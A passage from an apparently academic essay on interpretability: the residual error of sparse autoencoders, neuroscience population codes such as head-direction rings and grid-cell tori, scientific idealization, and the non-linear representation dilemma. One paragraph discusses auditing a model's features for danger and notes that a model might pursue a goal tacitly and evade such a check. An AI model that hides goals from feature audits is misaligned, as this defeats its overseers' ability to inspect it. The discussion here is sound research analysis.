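These comparisons are a good reason not to read the explained share as the share of features found, but they are weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing meaningful. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen feature. A drop from 85 to 79 percent explained also means 40 percent more error. Shi and colleagues cite a test on a known circuit in which an SAE with fixed random directions did much worse than trained SAEs.

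### What would remove the remainder?

| Cause | Larger dictionary | Another kind of dictionary | Consequence for the linear picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Would help, but might need a hundred times as many latents | More efficient training could find more of them | It can be true, with an incomplete list of features |
| Dense signals along a few directions | Little help if the number of active latents stays the same | A channel that is always on would capture them | Activations are linear but not entirely sparse |
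| Dense signal spread over many directions | Almost no help | No sparse dictionary would capture it | Sparse features describe only part of the activation |
| Curved features | Would help slowly | Entries with several dimensions would be more efficient | Sums of features survive, but not one direction per feature |
| Mistakes made by the SAE | May not help | Better training or a better encoder would help | None |

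The size of the remainder is therefore weak evidence against the linear picture, since SAEs can leave nearly a third of the variance unexplained even when that picture is exactly true. It is equally weak evidence that the picture is nearly complete, because the nonlinear error, which makes up about half of the remainder in the best-studied case, could be SAE mistakes, very rare features or errors in tiling curves.

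To narrow this down, researchers could build more realistic artificial activations from one-dimensional sparse features, matching a real model's number of dimensions, the frequencies of its features and how often they occur together. They could then train SAEs of increasing size on these activations. If the error leveled off as high as it does in Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs' own limitations would be enough to explain the floor. If it leveled off much lower, the difference would measure what the linear sparse picture leaves out.

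## What did neuroscience learn by moving from single cells to populations?

Neuroscientists argued over similar questions before interpretability researchers did. They first described what individual brain cells respond to, and later the joint activity of hundreds or thousands of cells. Populations had structure that is hard to see in single cells, and some activity that looked like noise varied with the animal's movements. But neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain's basic unit of computation is the cell or the population.

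### Tuning curves and the single-neuron doctrine

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A *tuning curve* shows how a neuron's average firing rate, in spikes per second, depends on a variable such as the angle of a line the animal sees. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that each fired most for edges at one angle. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported *place cells* in rats, each of which fires when the rat is in one part of its surroundings.

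In 1972, Horace Barlow built a general theory on findings of this kind and called it a neuron doctrine. He proposed that each high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that the brain represents a scene with as few active neurons as possible. This is close to the linear sparse view, except that Barlow gave each concept a neuron instead of a direction.

### Neurons that mix variables

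Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, don't fit the doctrine. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues described them in 2013 as having *mixed selectivity*. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that each such neuron encodes a different combination of variables. Mixed selectivity usually refers to nonlinear combinations.

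A small example shows why nonlinearity matters. Suppose a monkey should press a button for red pictures under one rule and for green pictures under another. Let c be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let t be 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The monkey should press when exactly one of c and t is 1. If every neuron's rate is a weighted sum of c and t, no weighted sum of the neurons can give the right answer. But if one neuron fires only when both are 1, its rate is ct, and

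c + t − 2ct

is 1 when the monkey should press and 0 otherwise.

With linear mixing, the population's activity is a color vector plus a rule vector, as in the linear sparse picture. With nonlinear mixing, the activity is a sum of feature vectors only if the combination of color and rule counts as its own feature, as "red square" might in an artificial network.

It isn't clear how common nonlinear mixing is. According to the review, researchers have found little purely linear mixing. Yet *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in the areas it covers, the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Theoretical work in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* suggests that nonlinear mixing would be useful even when no task requires it, because it makes stored information more reliable.

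### The ring for head direction

Head-direction cells fire when an animal faces a particular way. Suppose three of them prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each has the tuning curve

rate = 10 + 10 cos(heading − preferred heading).

When the animal faces 0 degrees, the three rates are (20, 5, 5). At 120 degrees they are (5, 20, 5), and at 180 degrees they are (0, 15, 15). As the animal turns full circle, the point with these rates as coordinates traces a closed loop. The ring therefore follows from the tuning curves, so finding it in an awake animal would add little if researchers had already measured those curves.

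Neuroscientists looked for the ring without using the tuning curves. They recorded from the anterodorsal thalamus, a small region deep in the brain, in seven freely moving mice. They counted each cell's spikes in windows of about a tenth of a second, so each window gave one point in a space with one dimension per recorded cell.

They then identified the shape of this cloud with *persistent homology*, which grows a ball around each point. Holes appear as the balls join up and disappear as the balls fill them. A hole that persists over a wide range of ball sizes is probably part of the shape rather than an accident of sampling. The mouse data had one such hole, as a ring does. Principal component analysis, which looks for flat subspaces, often missed the ring because the ring bends through many dimensions.

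The researchers fitted a closed curve to the cloud and assigned angles evenly along its length. After they matched the starting point and direction of travel, these angles closely followed the mouse's head direction. In one mouse, position on the ring accounted for about 94 percent of the covariance between cells, compared with 75 percent for the measured head angle. Position on the ring seems to reflect the brain's estimate of head direction, which can differ slightly from the true direction.

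The more important evidence is that the activity stayed on the same ring during REM sleep, when the mouse neither sees nor moves around. When the activity left the ring, it tended to return. Neuroscientists call a set of states with this property an *attractor*. The researchers also found no preferred stopping points along the ring, so heading appears to be a continuous variable, unlike the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B.

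The ring also let researchers test where the randomness in the circuit comes from. During REM sleep, the position on the ring drifted 20 to 50 times faster than in a model where each cell had independent noise. With N cells, only about 1/N of such noise pushes the activity along the ring. The researchers concluded that the circuit receives an input aligned with the ring, which during waking could carry how fast the head is turning.

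In other stages of sleep, the ring became a cone. The angle still encoded heading, and the distance from the tip followed the population's overall firing rate. The weekday circle in GPT-2 is also closer to a cone.

*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes a similar ring in another brain region, the postsubiculum, during wakefulness and REM sleep. But head direction may be an unusually clean case. Humphries (2020) points out in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* that it is uncertain whether many other neural systems have such a low, well-defined number of dimensions.

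### The torus for grid cells

Grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position, fire at many places arranged in a repeating hexagonal pattern. They form groups called modules, and the cells in a module have the same pattern shifted by different amounts. When the animal moves one full period of the pattern along either of two independent directions, the whole module returns to its original state. Joining both pairs of opposite edges of one repeating tile therefore gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

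*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) tested this in rats by recording many grid cells at once. It used persistent homology, which can recognize a torus by its single connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed hollow. The activity of individual grid-cell modules had this shape. Each position on the torus corresponded to positions in the rat's surroundings, and the cells kept their places on the torus in different rooms and during sleep.

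The torus also appears when the animal moves in only one dimension. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. The torus can't be a copy of what the mice were doing at the time, so it probably reflects how the circuit is organized. The circle of months in a language model is harder to interpret because it matches a pattern in the training text.

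However, the hexagonal patterns may not be enough to make the torus visible. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) shifted recorded spikes by random amounts. Shifts of about 100 milliseconds had little effect, but shifts of 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus while leaving the hexagonal patterns mostly intact. They concluded that rhythmic changes in firing are key to the torus's appearance. The torus is still real, but it depends on the timing of activity across the population as well as on each cell's map of space.

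### Rotations in motor cortex

In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a more radical change of view in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*. Researchers had long argued about which aspect of a movement each motor cortex neuron encodes, such as the hand's direction or speed. The paper suggested that the neurons might instead work together to generate movement, and that each neuron's tuning might be only a side effect.

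They analyzed 469 neurons recorded one or a few at a time in four monkeys, plus two larger sets recorded with electrode arrays. The monkeys made 27 to 108 kinds of reach, depending on the dataset. For each kind, the researchers averaged the neurons' firing rates over many repetitions and kept the six main axes of variation. They then fitted

rate of change of x = Mx,

where x is the population's position along those axes and M is *skew-symmetric*, so that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. In two dimensions, this rule moves the point (x, y) in the direction (−ωy, ωx), always at right angles to its position, so it travels in a circle. The method, called jPCA, picks out the plane with the strongest rotation.

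The activity rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even though the reaches were not rhythmic. The main plane of rotation accounted for 28 percent of the variance on average, and two or three such planes accounted for 50 to 70 percent. Simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity showed no consistent rotation, and neither did the recorded muscle activity. The rotation was about equally fast for slow and fast reaches, but larger for fast ones.

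Churchland and colleagues reproduced a shoulder muscle's activity by adding two brief oscillations, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. But they chose the size and timing of the oscillations separately for each reach, so the close fit shows only that the brain could produce movements this way.

*Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler description of the same data. When the 218 neurons in one dataset were sorted by when each fired most, the order stayed roughly the same across reaches. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's a cosine, plotting them against each other gives a circle, so any consistent sequence of peaks can look like a rotation.

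To test this, they simulated neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each neuron peaked one millisecond after the previous one, with a random height for each condition. At first jPCA returned noise, because it begins by subtracting each neuron's average over all conditions, which removes any sequence they share. When Lebedev and colleagues started the sequence at different times in different conditions, the circles appeared. The circles did not appear when all the neurons peaked together.

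This convincingly shows that finding a rotation is not enough to establish how motor cortex works. The rotation is still not an artifact of the method, because the neurons really do peak in sequence. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* replicated the rotations for reaching but found them weak or absent for grasping, so the method doesn't produce them for every movement.

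The cause of the rotations is still disputed. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to waves of activity that pass across the neurons. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* also reports rotations in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position. Motor cortex might therefore be part of a loop that corrects the arm's position, rather than generating the rotations by itself.

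### Signals in supposed noise

Neurons in the visual cortex are active even in the dark. Researchers often treated this spontaneous activity as noise, along with the variation in responses to the same picture. In 2019, neuroscientists tested whether the spontaneous activity had structure by recording about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. The mice were mostly in darkness and were free to run on a ball.

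Researchers divided the neurons into two groups and used half of the recording to find patterns of activity that varied together in both. If a pattern reflected only independent noise in each cell, the two groups' activity should no longer be correlated in the other half. The shared portion of the variance was 97 percent for the strongest pattern, about 50 percent for the 50th and 9 percent for the 512th.

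Much of this shared activity varied with the mouse's behavior. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movement predicted 17 percent of the shared variance in the first 128 patterns. Sixteen variables extracted from a video of the mouse's face predicted 31 percent. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, reached a similar conclusion in animals performing a well-learned task.

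When the mice saw pictures, the visual signal was added to the behavioral one in a nearly separate subspace, with only one dimension shared. A linear classifier identifying which of 32 pictures a mouse saw was wrong 10 percent of the time using the visual dimensions and 57 percent using the behavioral dimensions. This partly fits the linear account, in which separate contributions add up. But the size of the visual response also rose and fell with the mouse's behavior, which is a multiplicative effect rather than an additive one.

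So a researcher who recorded only the pictures would have mistaken a signal for noise. But not all the variability was necessarily signal, since about a third of the variance in the 128 patterns was not shared between the two groups of neurons, and most of the shared variance had no known meaning. The experiment also doesn't show that the visual cortex uses the information about the face.

### Dimensionality that keeps rising

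If a population encodes only a few variables, the number of dimensions its activity fills should level off as researchers record more neurons. A common measure of this number is the *participation ratio*,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal axis. Three equal variances give D = 3, but variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only 1.5.

For N neurons with equal variance whose correlations have an average square of r², the formula becomes

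D = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r²).

If r² is 0.01, D is 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000, and it can never exceed 100. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that D grew linearly with N in rats. Such growth in a small sample doesn't show that D has no limit, because D grows almost in proportion to N when N is small.

Much larger recordings have not settled how many dimensions population activity has. A team at Rockefeller University recorded about one million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half of the variance lay in only 16 dimensions related to behavior, but the total number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, and the team found no upper limit. Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory developed the recording technique, suggests in Rockefeller's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*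 that earlier studies may have underestimated dimensionality because they recorded too few neurons.

*The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* reaches the opposite conclusion for neurons sampled at random, because the average squared covariance in the formula above stays above zero. It suggests that dimensionality may seem to grow without limit if researchers first record neighboring neurons with similar functions. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* also finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

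Part of the disagreement comes from how dimensionality is measured. In the visual cortex experiment, the shared variance of the nth pattern fell roughly as n^(−1.14). If that trend continued forever, infinitely many dimensions would carry a shared signal, but the participation ratio, another measure of dimensionality, would never exceed about 41. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues that activity can be both high-dimensional and low-dimensional because dimensionality has no universal definition.

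### Cells, populations or both

Humphries distinguishes a weak and a strong principle of dimension reduction. The weak principle is that reducing the activity of thousands of neurons to a few dimensions is a useful way to make sense of data. The strong principle is that the circuit computes with those dimensions, and the many neurons are a noisy but robust way of implementing them. In its most extreme form, the strong principle treats the tuning of single cells as a by-product of the population's activity.

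Finding a low number of dimensions doesn't establish the strong principle, because a simple task may use only a few of the dimensions available to a population. Linear methods can also overcount dimensions, because they count those of the space a curved surface occupies rather than those of the surface itself. Humphries also warns that reducing dimensions removes "soloist" neurons, whose activity is largely independent of the rest, although modeling suggests that these neurons may respond to pictures most consistently. He concludes that the brain probably uses both principles.

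David Barack and John Krakauer took a stronger position in 2021. They distinguish a *Sherringtonian* view, which explains cognition by specific neurons and their connections, from a *Hopfieldian* view, which explains it by movement through spaces that populations of neurons implement. They argue that only the Hopfieldian view can supply the main explanations of cognition, and that individual cells and connections play a secondary role.

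Defenders of single cells can reply that a population's only connections are those between its neurons. Some cells also have specific roles. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* describes a theory called *functional specialization* as complementary to mixed selectivity. In this theory, circuits perform particular computations for many tasks, and their neurons encode only the variables those computations need.

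Christopher Langdon, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel argued in 2023 that researchers should connect the two descriptions. In flies, this is fairly easy because the head-direction neurons form a physical ring, and a bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. In less orderly circuits, the link may lie in the pattern of connections. In the simplest case, the table of connection strengths is W = mnᵀ, where m and n are vectors with one entry per neuron. If r is the vector of firing rates, the neurons receive the input

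Wr = m(n · r).

The circuit reads the population's activity along the direction n and writes the result along m, so a direction describes the wiring as well as summarizing the activity.

The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B supports this combined approach because explaining it requires both individual neurons and circular representations. But a transformer's residual stream is a sum of vectors and has no neurons of its own, so the case for analyzing single units is weaker there than in an MLP or a brain.

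### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, read all its connections and repeat a run exactly. This removes several of the difficulties described above. Recording more neurons can't raise the number of dimensions, because all of them are already recorded, and no unrecorded face movement can explain a change in activity. In the mouse study of sleep, researchers couldn't tell whether the thalamus maintained the ring by itself or with help from other regions, but in an artificial network they could test this by holding the other components fixed.

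The test that separated signal from noise in the visual cortex doesn't transfer directly to model activations. If researchers divided an activation's entries into two groups, both would depend on the same text and weights, and neither would contain independent noise. Agreement between the groups would therefore not distinguish useful structure from a by-product. Researchers could make better use of the precedent by trying to predict SAE errors from properties of the text that nobody has yet considered, then changing the predicted parts of the activation and measuring the effect.

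Complete access to a model also doesn't solve the problem that Lebedev and colleagues raised, which is that several mechanisms could have produced the same shape, even if it is real, strong and repeatable. A narrow set of prompts can also make a model look simpler than it is, just as a simple task can make a brain look simpler than it is.

The clearest neural manifolds come from circuits that seem to do only one job. In awake mice, the recorded thalamic cells appeared to encode only heading, so the whole population's activity formed a ring. A language model's activation contains many features at once, so researchers must choose a subspace or a set of prompts before they can see a circle. The neuroscience cases are therefore good evidence that networks can compute with curved population codes, but weaker evidence about how a language model divides its activations into features.

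## Can the linear picture be false and still be good science?

A description can be false in some respects and still be good science. Physicists treat the Earth as a single point when they calculate its path around the Sun. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood like this an *idealization*. Researchers can defend the linear sparse picture the same way when they use it to detect or steer a single concept, but not when they use it as a complete list of the units a network computes with. A separate argument for explaining networks with linear maps would hold even if networks were not linear, because without a restriction like linearity, a researcher can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

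### The ideal gas law and its corrections

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas:

PV = nRT,

where R is a constant. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space and exert no forces on one another. Both assumptions are false, and the van der Waals equation corrects them:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

The constant b allows for the space the particles occupy, and a allows for their attraction to one another. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. With the standard constants for carbon dioxide, one mole at 300 kelvin should have these pressures:

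| Equation | Pressure in 24 liters | Pressure in 0.5 liters |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 1.04 bar | 49.9 bar |
| Corrected for the particles' size only | 1.04 bar | 54.5 bar |
| Corrected for their attraction only | 1.03 bar | 35.3 bar |
| Corrected for both | 1.03 bar | 40.0 bar |

The two corrections together change the pressure by less than half a percent in the large container but lower it by a fifth in the small one. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use the gas law to explain how a correction can justify the simpler equation by identifying the conditions (low pressure and high temperature) in which that equation is safe to use. The van der Waals equation is itself an idealization, since it treats particles as featureless hard spheres. But it fits real gases better than the ideal gas law does and, unlike that law, predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid.

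A single correction doesn't always help. In the small container, allowing only for the particles' size raises the prediction from 49.9 bar to 54.5 bar, which is further from the full equation's 40.0 bar.

### Simplifications to remove and simplifications to keep

In 1985, the philosopher Ernan McMullin described *Galilean idealization*, in which scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable, then gradually put the complications back. McMullin argued that when such corrections work, they are evidence that the original model resembled the real system. If the model were only a formula that happened to fit the data, we would have no reason to expect that correcting one of its false assumptions would improve its predictions.

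One of McMullin's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron moves around the nucleus in fixed orbits. Bohr ignored relativity. As Luo and Chua recount, Arnold Sommerfeld later included it, and the corrected model predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum. Yet physicists eventually gave up the orbits. A model can improve and still be wrong about what exists, so better predictions from a corrected linear picture would not prove that features are a network's real units.

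Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* distinguishes Galilean idealization from *minimalist idealization*, which keeps only the factors that matter most to what a scientist wants to explain. Nobody plans to remove these simplifications, because more detail would make the explanation worse.

Potochnik defends such lasting simplifications in *Idealization and Many Aims*. Biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinitely large population, which removes the effects of chance on which traits spread. This assumption works for studying selection even when chance had some influence, but it is useless for studying chance itself. Potochnik requires an assumption's departure from the truth to be insignificant given the assumption's role and the model's purpose. For example, scientists can assume that gas particles have no size without claiming that this is true, but the same statement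 would be unacceptable as the central claim of a theory about what gases consist of.

By this standard, "activations are sparse sums of directions" is a reasonable assumption for a tool that looks for a direction for Korean text. The same statement is not acceptable as a claim about what activations consist of, because it can't account for all circles and onion representations.

Potochnik also thinks that one system can follow several patterns at once, and that the right one to describe depends on the question. A sealed can of gas obeys the ideal gas law approximately and a version of the van der Waals equation more closely. Claude's character count is similar, because ten latents and one curve describe nearly the same part of the activation. On Potochnik's view, researchers don't have to choose one description for every question.

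Philosophers disagree about how much checking an idealization needs. Potochnik has argued that scientists put little effort into removing idealizations or even controlling their influence, and in *Abandoning Veritism* places the burden of proof on those who think explanations must be true. Luo and Chua agree that scientists can't check a model against a complete description of the world, because nobody has one. But scientists can and do compare models with less idealized ones and with measurements. Interpretability researchers don't yet know the range in which the linear picture is reliable, so they have good reason to follow Luo and Chua. Even Potochnik requires the causal pattern a model describes to be present in the system. For a direction in a network, that means testing its effects with interventions.

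### Have corrections improved the linear picture?

On paper, the best-known corrections to the linear picture resemble the van der Waals equation, which reduces to the ideal gas law when its correction terms are zero. The equations of Engels and colleagues and of Bhalla and colleagues both reduce to the linear picture if every feature has a single direction.

It is also possible to calculate how large an error the simpler picture makes. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly along an arc of a circle around the origin, and a dictionary has only one direction for the feature, through the middle of the arc. The share of the squared length that this direction misses is

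1/2 − sin(2α) ÷ 4α,

where α is half the arc's angle, in radians. This comes to 1 percent for an arc of 20 degrees, 18 percent for 90 degrees and 50 percent for a full circle. The linear picture is therefore very accurate for short arcs, much as the gas law is at low pressure.

Whether an error of 1 percent is small depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the feature is temperature, the direction through the middle of the arc indicates that a text mentions a temperature, but almost all the information about which temperature is in the missing 1 percent. Luo and Chua make the same point about a stick figure, which is accurate enough for studying how a person's limbs swing while walking but useless for studying facial expressions.

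Corrections to the linear picture have improved particular explanations but have not yet produced a better general account. Steering along a curve usually works better than steering in a straight line, but a group of latents can follow the same curve. Delisle and Tan gave the largest direction its own channel, which made a large difference in only one of nine models.

A plausible correction can also mislead. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers first when it adds months, although the months' circular arrangement in the model suggests that it adds them by moving around the circle.

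False assumptions may also be inseparable. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues against defending idealizations as harmless distortions that scientists can isolate from the rest of a model. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* similarly questions whether a successful model divides into accurate parts that explain its success and inaccurate parts that don't matter. SAEs illustrate this problem, because the latents they use for curves are not available for rare features. Removing one false assumption can therefore change the errors that come from the others.

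Luo and Chua describe a check that doesn't require separating the assumptions. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that the singularities in them came from this assumption. Later theorems derived singularities without it. Interpretability researchers could similarly check whether a feature found by an SAE also appears with a method that doesn't reward sparsity. One candidate is Huang and Hahn's method, which divides activations into subspaces without a dictionary.

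### Smith's case against a complete catalog

Smith thinks the strong claim, that networks represent all or nearly all features as directions, is probably false. Many researchers also assume that each direction stands for one simple concept that people can understand, but Smith points out that this could be false even if every feature were linear. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to count the repetitions, and a network might have a direction for such a count. That direction would matter to the computation without matching anything in the text, so someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to interpret it. It also isn't clear what makes a concept simple, since "dog" can be one concept or hundreds of breeds.

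Smith's more fundamental objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between *explicit* and *tacit* representation. A chess program might choose a move because it has searched many moves ahead. It acts as if it knows that the move is better, but its reasons may not be stored anywhere as a separate item. Explicit representations can't explain everything, because some process has to produce and use them. For example, saying that a network recognizes Arabic using an Arabic feature doesn't explain how it computes that feature.

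This is a strong argument against treating a list of features as a full explanation of a network, but a weaker one against the equation that describes activations as sums of directions, because every intermediate state of the chess program's search could be a sparse sum even if the program's preference depends on the whole search.

The argument matters for one AI safety proposal, which is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. If a model pursued a goal tacitly, the goal might not be on the list. Smith thinks explicit features may be perfectly adequate for the more modest aim of finding some examples of worrying behavior. Smith later wrote that the essay should have said the strong claim was wrong, not that it could be wrong, but still regarded SAEs as useful approximations for exploring a model.

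One reader objected that existing methods can't show whether the strong claim is false or whether it is true but people can't understand many of the features. Smith answered that a structure would count against the claim if it had a clear function but didn't fit the claim's description of features, and cited the circles found by Engels and colleagues as evidence against one-dimensional features. This answer works only if the claim's defenders don't widen the definition of a feature each time such a structure is found, and Smith acknowledged that they often do.

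### Olah's defense of imperfect frames

In the note for Anthropic, Olah argues that imperfect theories "can still be productive" and that researchers should expect their definitions to change as they learn more. His own revision drops the requirement that features be one-dimensional but keeps the requirement that they add and scale. In effect, this treats one-dimensionality as a Galilean idealization and addition as the part of the picture that has to be true.

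The results so far partly support Olah's confidence. Superposition theory suggested that a sparse dictionary should recover features, and SAEs then found many interpretable directions. Smith, too, considers this a scientific success.

### Manifolds as the basic unit

Bhalla and colleagues want to replace directions with manifolds. Their more cautious claim is that interpretability methods should look for whole geometric objects instead of assembling them afterwards from separate latents. Their bolder claim is that these objects are likely to be the units of computation.

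Their evidence includes steering experiments in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually between the averages for different values, the model's answers changed smoothly on tasks such as naming a color from its numerical code. They also argue that manifolds would explain several known problems with SAEs, such as unstable latents and unreliable steering. A latent would also be hard to interpret if it represented only part of a manifold.

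Each of these failures could have other causes, even though explaining several of them with one idea is attractive. For instance, unstable latents also appeared in a GPT-2 with random weights. Smooth changes in output don't prove that a model computes with a curve, since the weekdays are probably seven separate states. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe their use of the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

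The cautious claim is easier to accept. A ray is one kind of manifold, so a method that looks for manifolds can still find ordinary directions. But a curve with enough bends can pass through any finite set of points, so a researcher could describe all of a model's recorded activations as one long curve and learn nothing. The proposal therefore needs some limit on which curves count as features.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

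Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a similar problem affects interventions. They study *causal abstraction*, in which a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. A typical test has four steps:

1. Convert the activation into a new list of numbers of the same length, using an invertible function called an *alignment map*.
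2. Assign some of the new numbers to a variable in the algorithm.
3. Replace those numbers with their values from a different input, convert the list back into an activation, and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the output is the one the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The share of tests that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Most researchers use a linear alignment map, usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

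1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite strings of text do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is an activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second one almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first. In practice, though, language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

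Suppose a network decides whether two digits are equal, and the proposed algorithm stores the first digit and then compares it with the second. If we run the algorithm on 11 but replace the stored first digit with the one from 00, it compares 0 with 1 and outputs "different". Since every input has its own activation, the new list can identify both original inputs. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore convert each mixture of two inputs into an activation that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm. The test then succeeds even if the network never stored the first digit separately.

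### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The first experiment used a small three-layer network that reads two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, but it fitted every layer almost perfectly when the map was an invertible neural network. The most complex map even reached more than 80 percent accuracy on networks with random weights.

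An algorithm that stores the first item itself was harder to match, staying near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm, so in practice, matching any algorithm depends on having a large enough map.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. But nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random.

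The largest model began to improve at the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, and even before it began. Simpler nonlinear maps reached that accuracy only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model.

Networks with random weights can't solve the task, so the theorem's fifth assumption excludes them. The results for these networks are even more worrying than the theorem, because if a map can match an algorithm perfectly to a network that can't do the task, much of the solution must come from the map.

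### How far does the argument support linear maps?

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and that such a map could amount to memorizing the right response for every pair of inputs. Their nonlinear map worked on new sentences when the training and test names overlapped but failed when they didn't, so an ordinary test on new data would have missed the problem.

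Linear maps don't avoid the problem completely. In the Pythia experiments, they were sometimes more accurate on the task than the model itself, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the solution. Researchers might instead prefer the simplest map that works well, but an older debate about probes, which face the same problem, never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear.

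The theorem is about unrestricted maps, so it isn't an objection to every nonlinear description. Reading a weekday from its angle is nonlinear, but once someone has chosen the plane, there is little left to adjust. The probe for onion representations is also nonlinear, but it follows a fixed procedure. Researchers can check a map's flexibility directly, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did by fitting their helix to shuffled numbers.

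### A fact about networks or a rule for explanations?

"Linearity" can mean a claim about networks, that they store features as directions, or a rule for researchers, that they should use only linear maps unless they have a good reason not to. The dilemma supports the rule but gives no evidence for the claim, because the theorem applies equally to a network that stores everything nonlinearly. Onion representations refute the claim if it is meant to cover all networks, but researchers still need a rule about which maps to use.

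A researcher who follows the rule will find only linear explanations, so finding many of them is not evidence that networks are linear throughout. A failed linear search also doesn't prove that a variable is absent, as the smallest GRUs showed. Using unrestricted maps instead carries a different risk, because they can find algorithms that aren't there.

A nonlinear hypothesis, such as a circle, can also be much simpler and stricter than a general linear map. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions, which is a linear map, has about 8.4 million adjustable angles. Specifying a circle in that space takes only about 8,000 numbers for its plane, two for its center and one for its radius.

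A better rule would limit how freely any map, linear or not, can adapt to the data. Researchers could fit a circle to the activations for ten of the months, predict where the other two should lie, and test whether moving activations to those points makes the model treat them as the missing months. They could then repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model, where it should fail.
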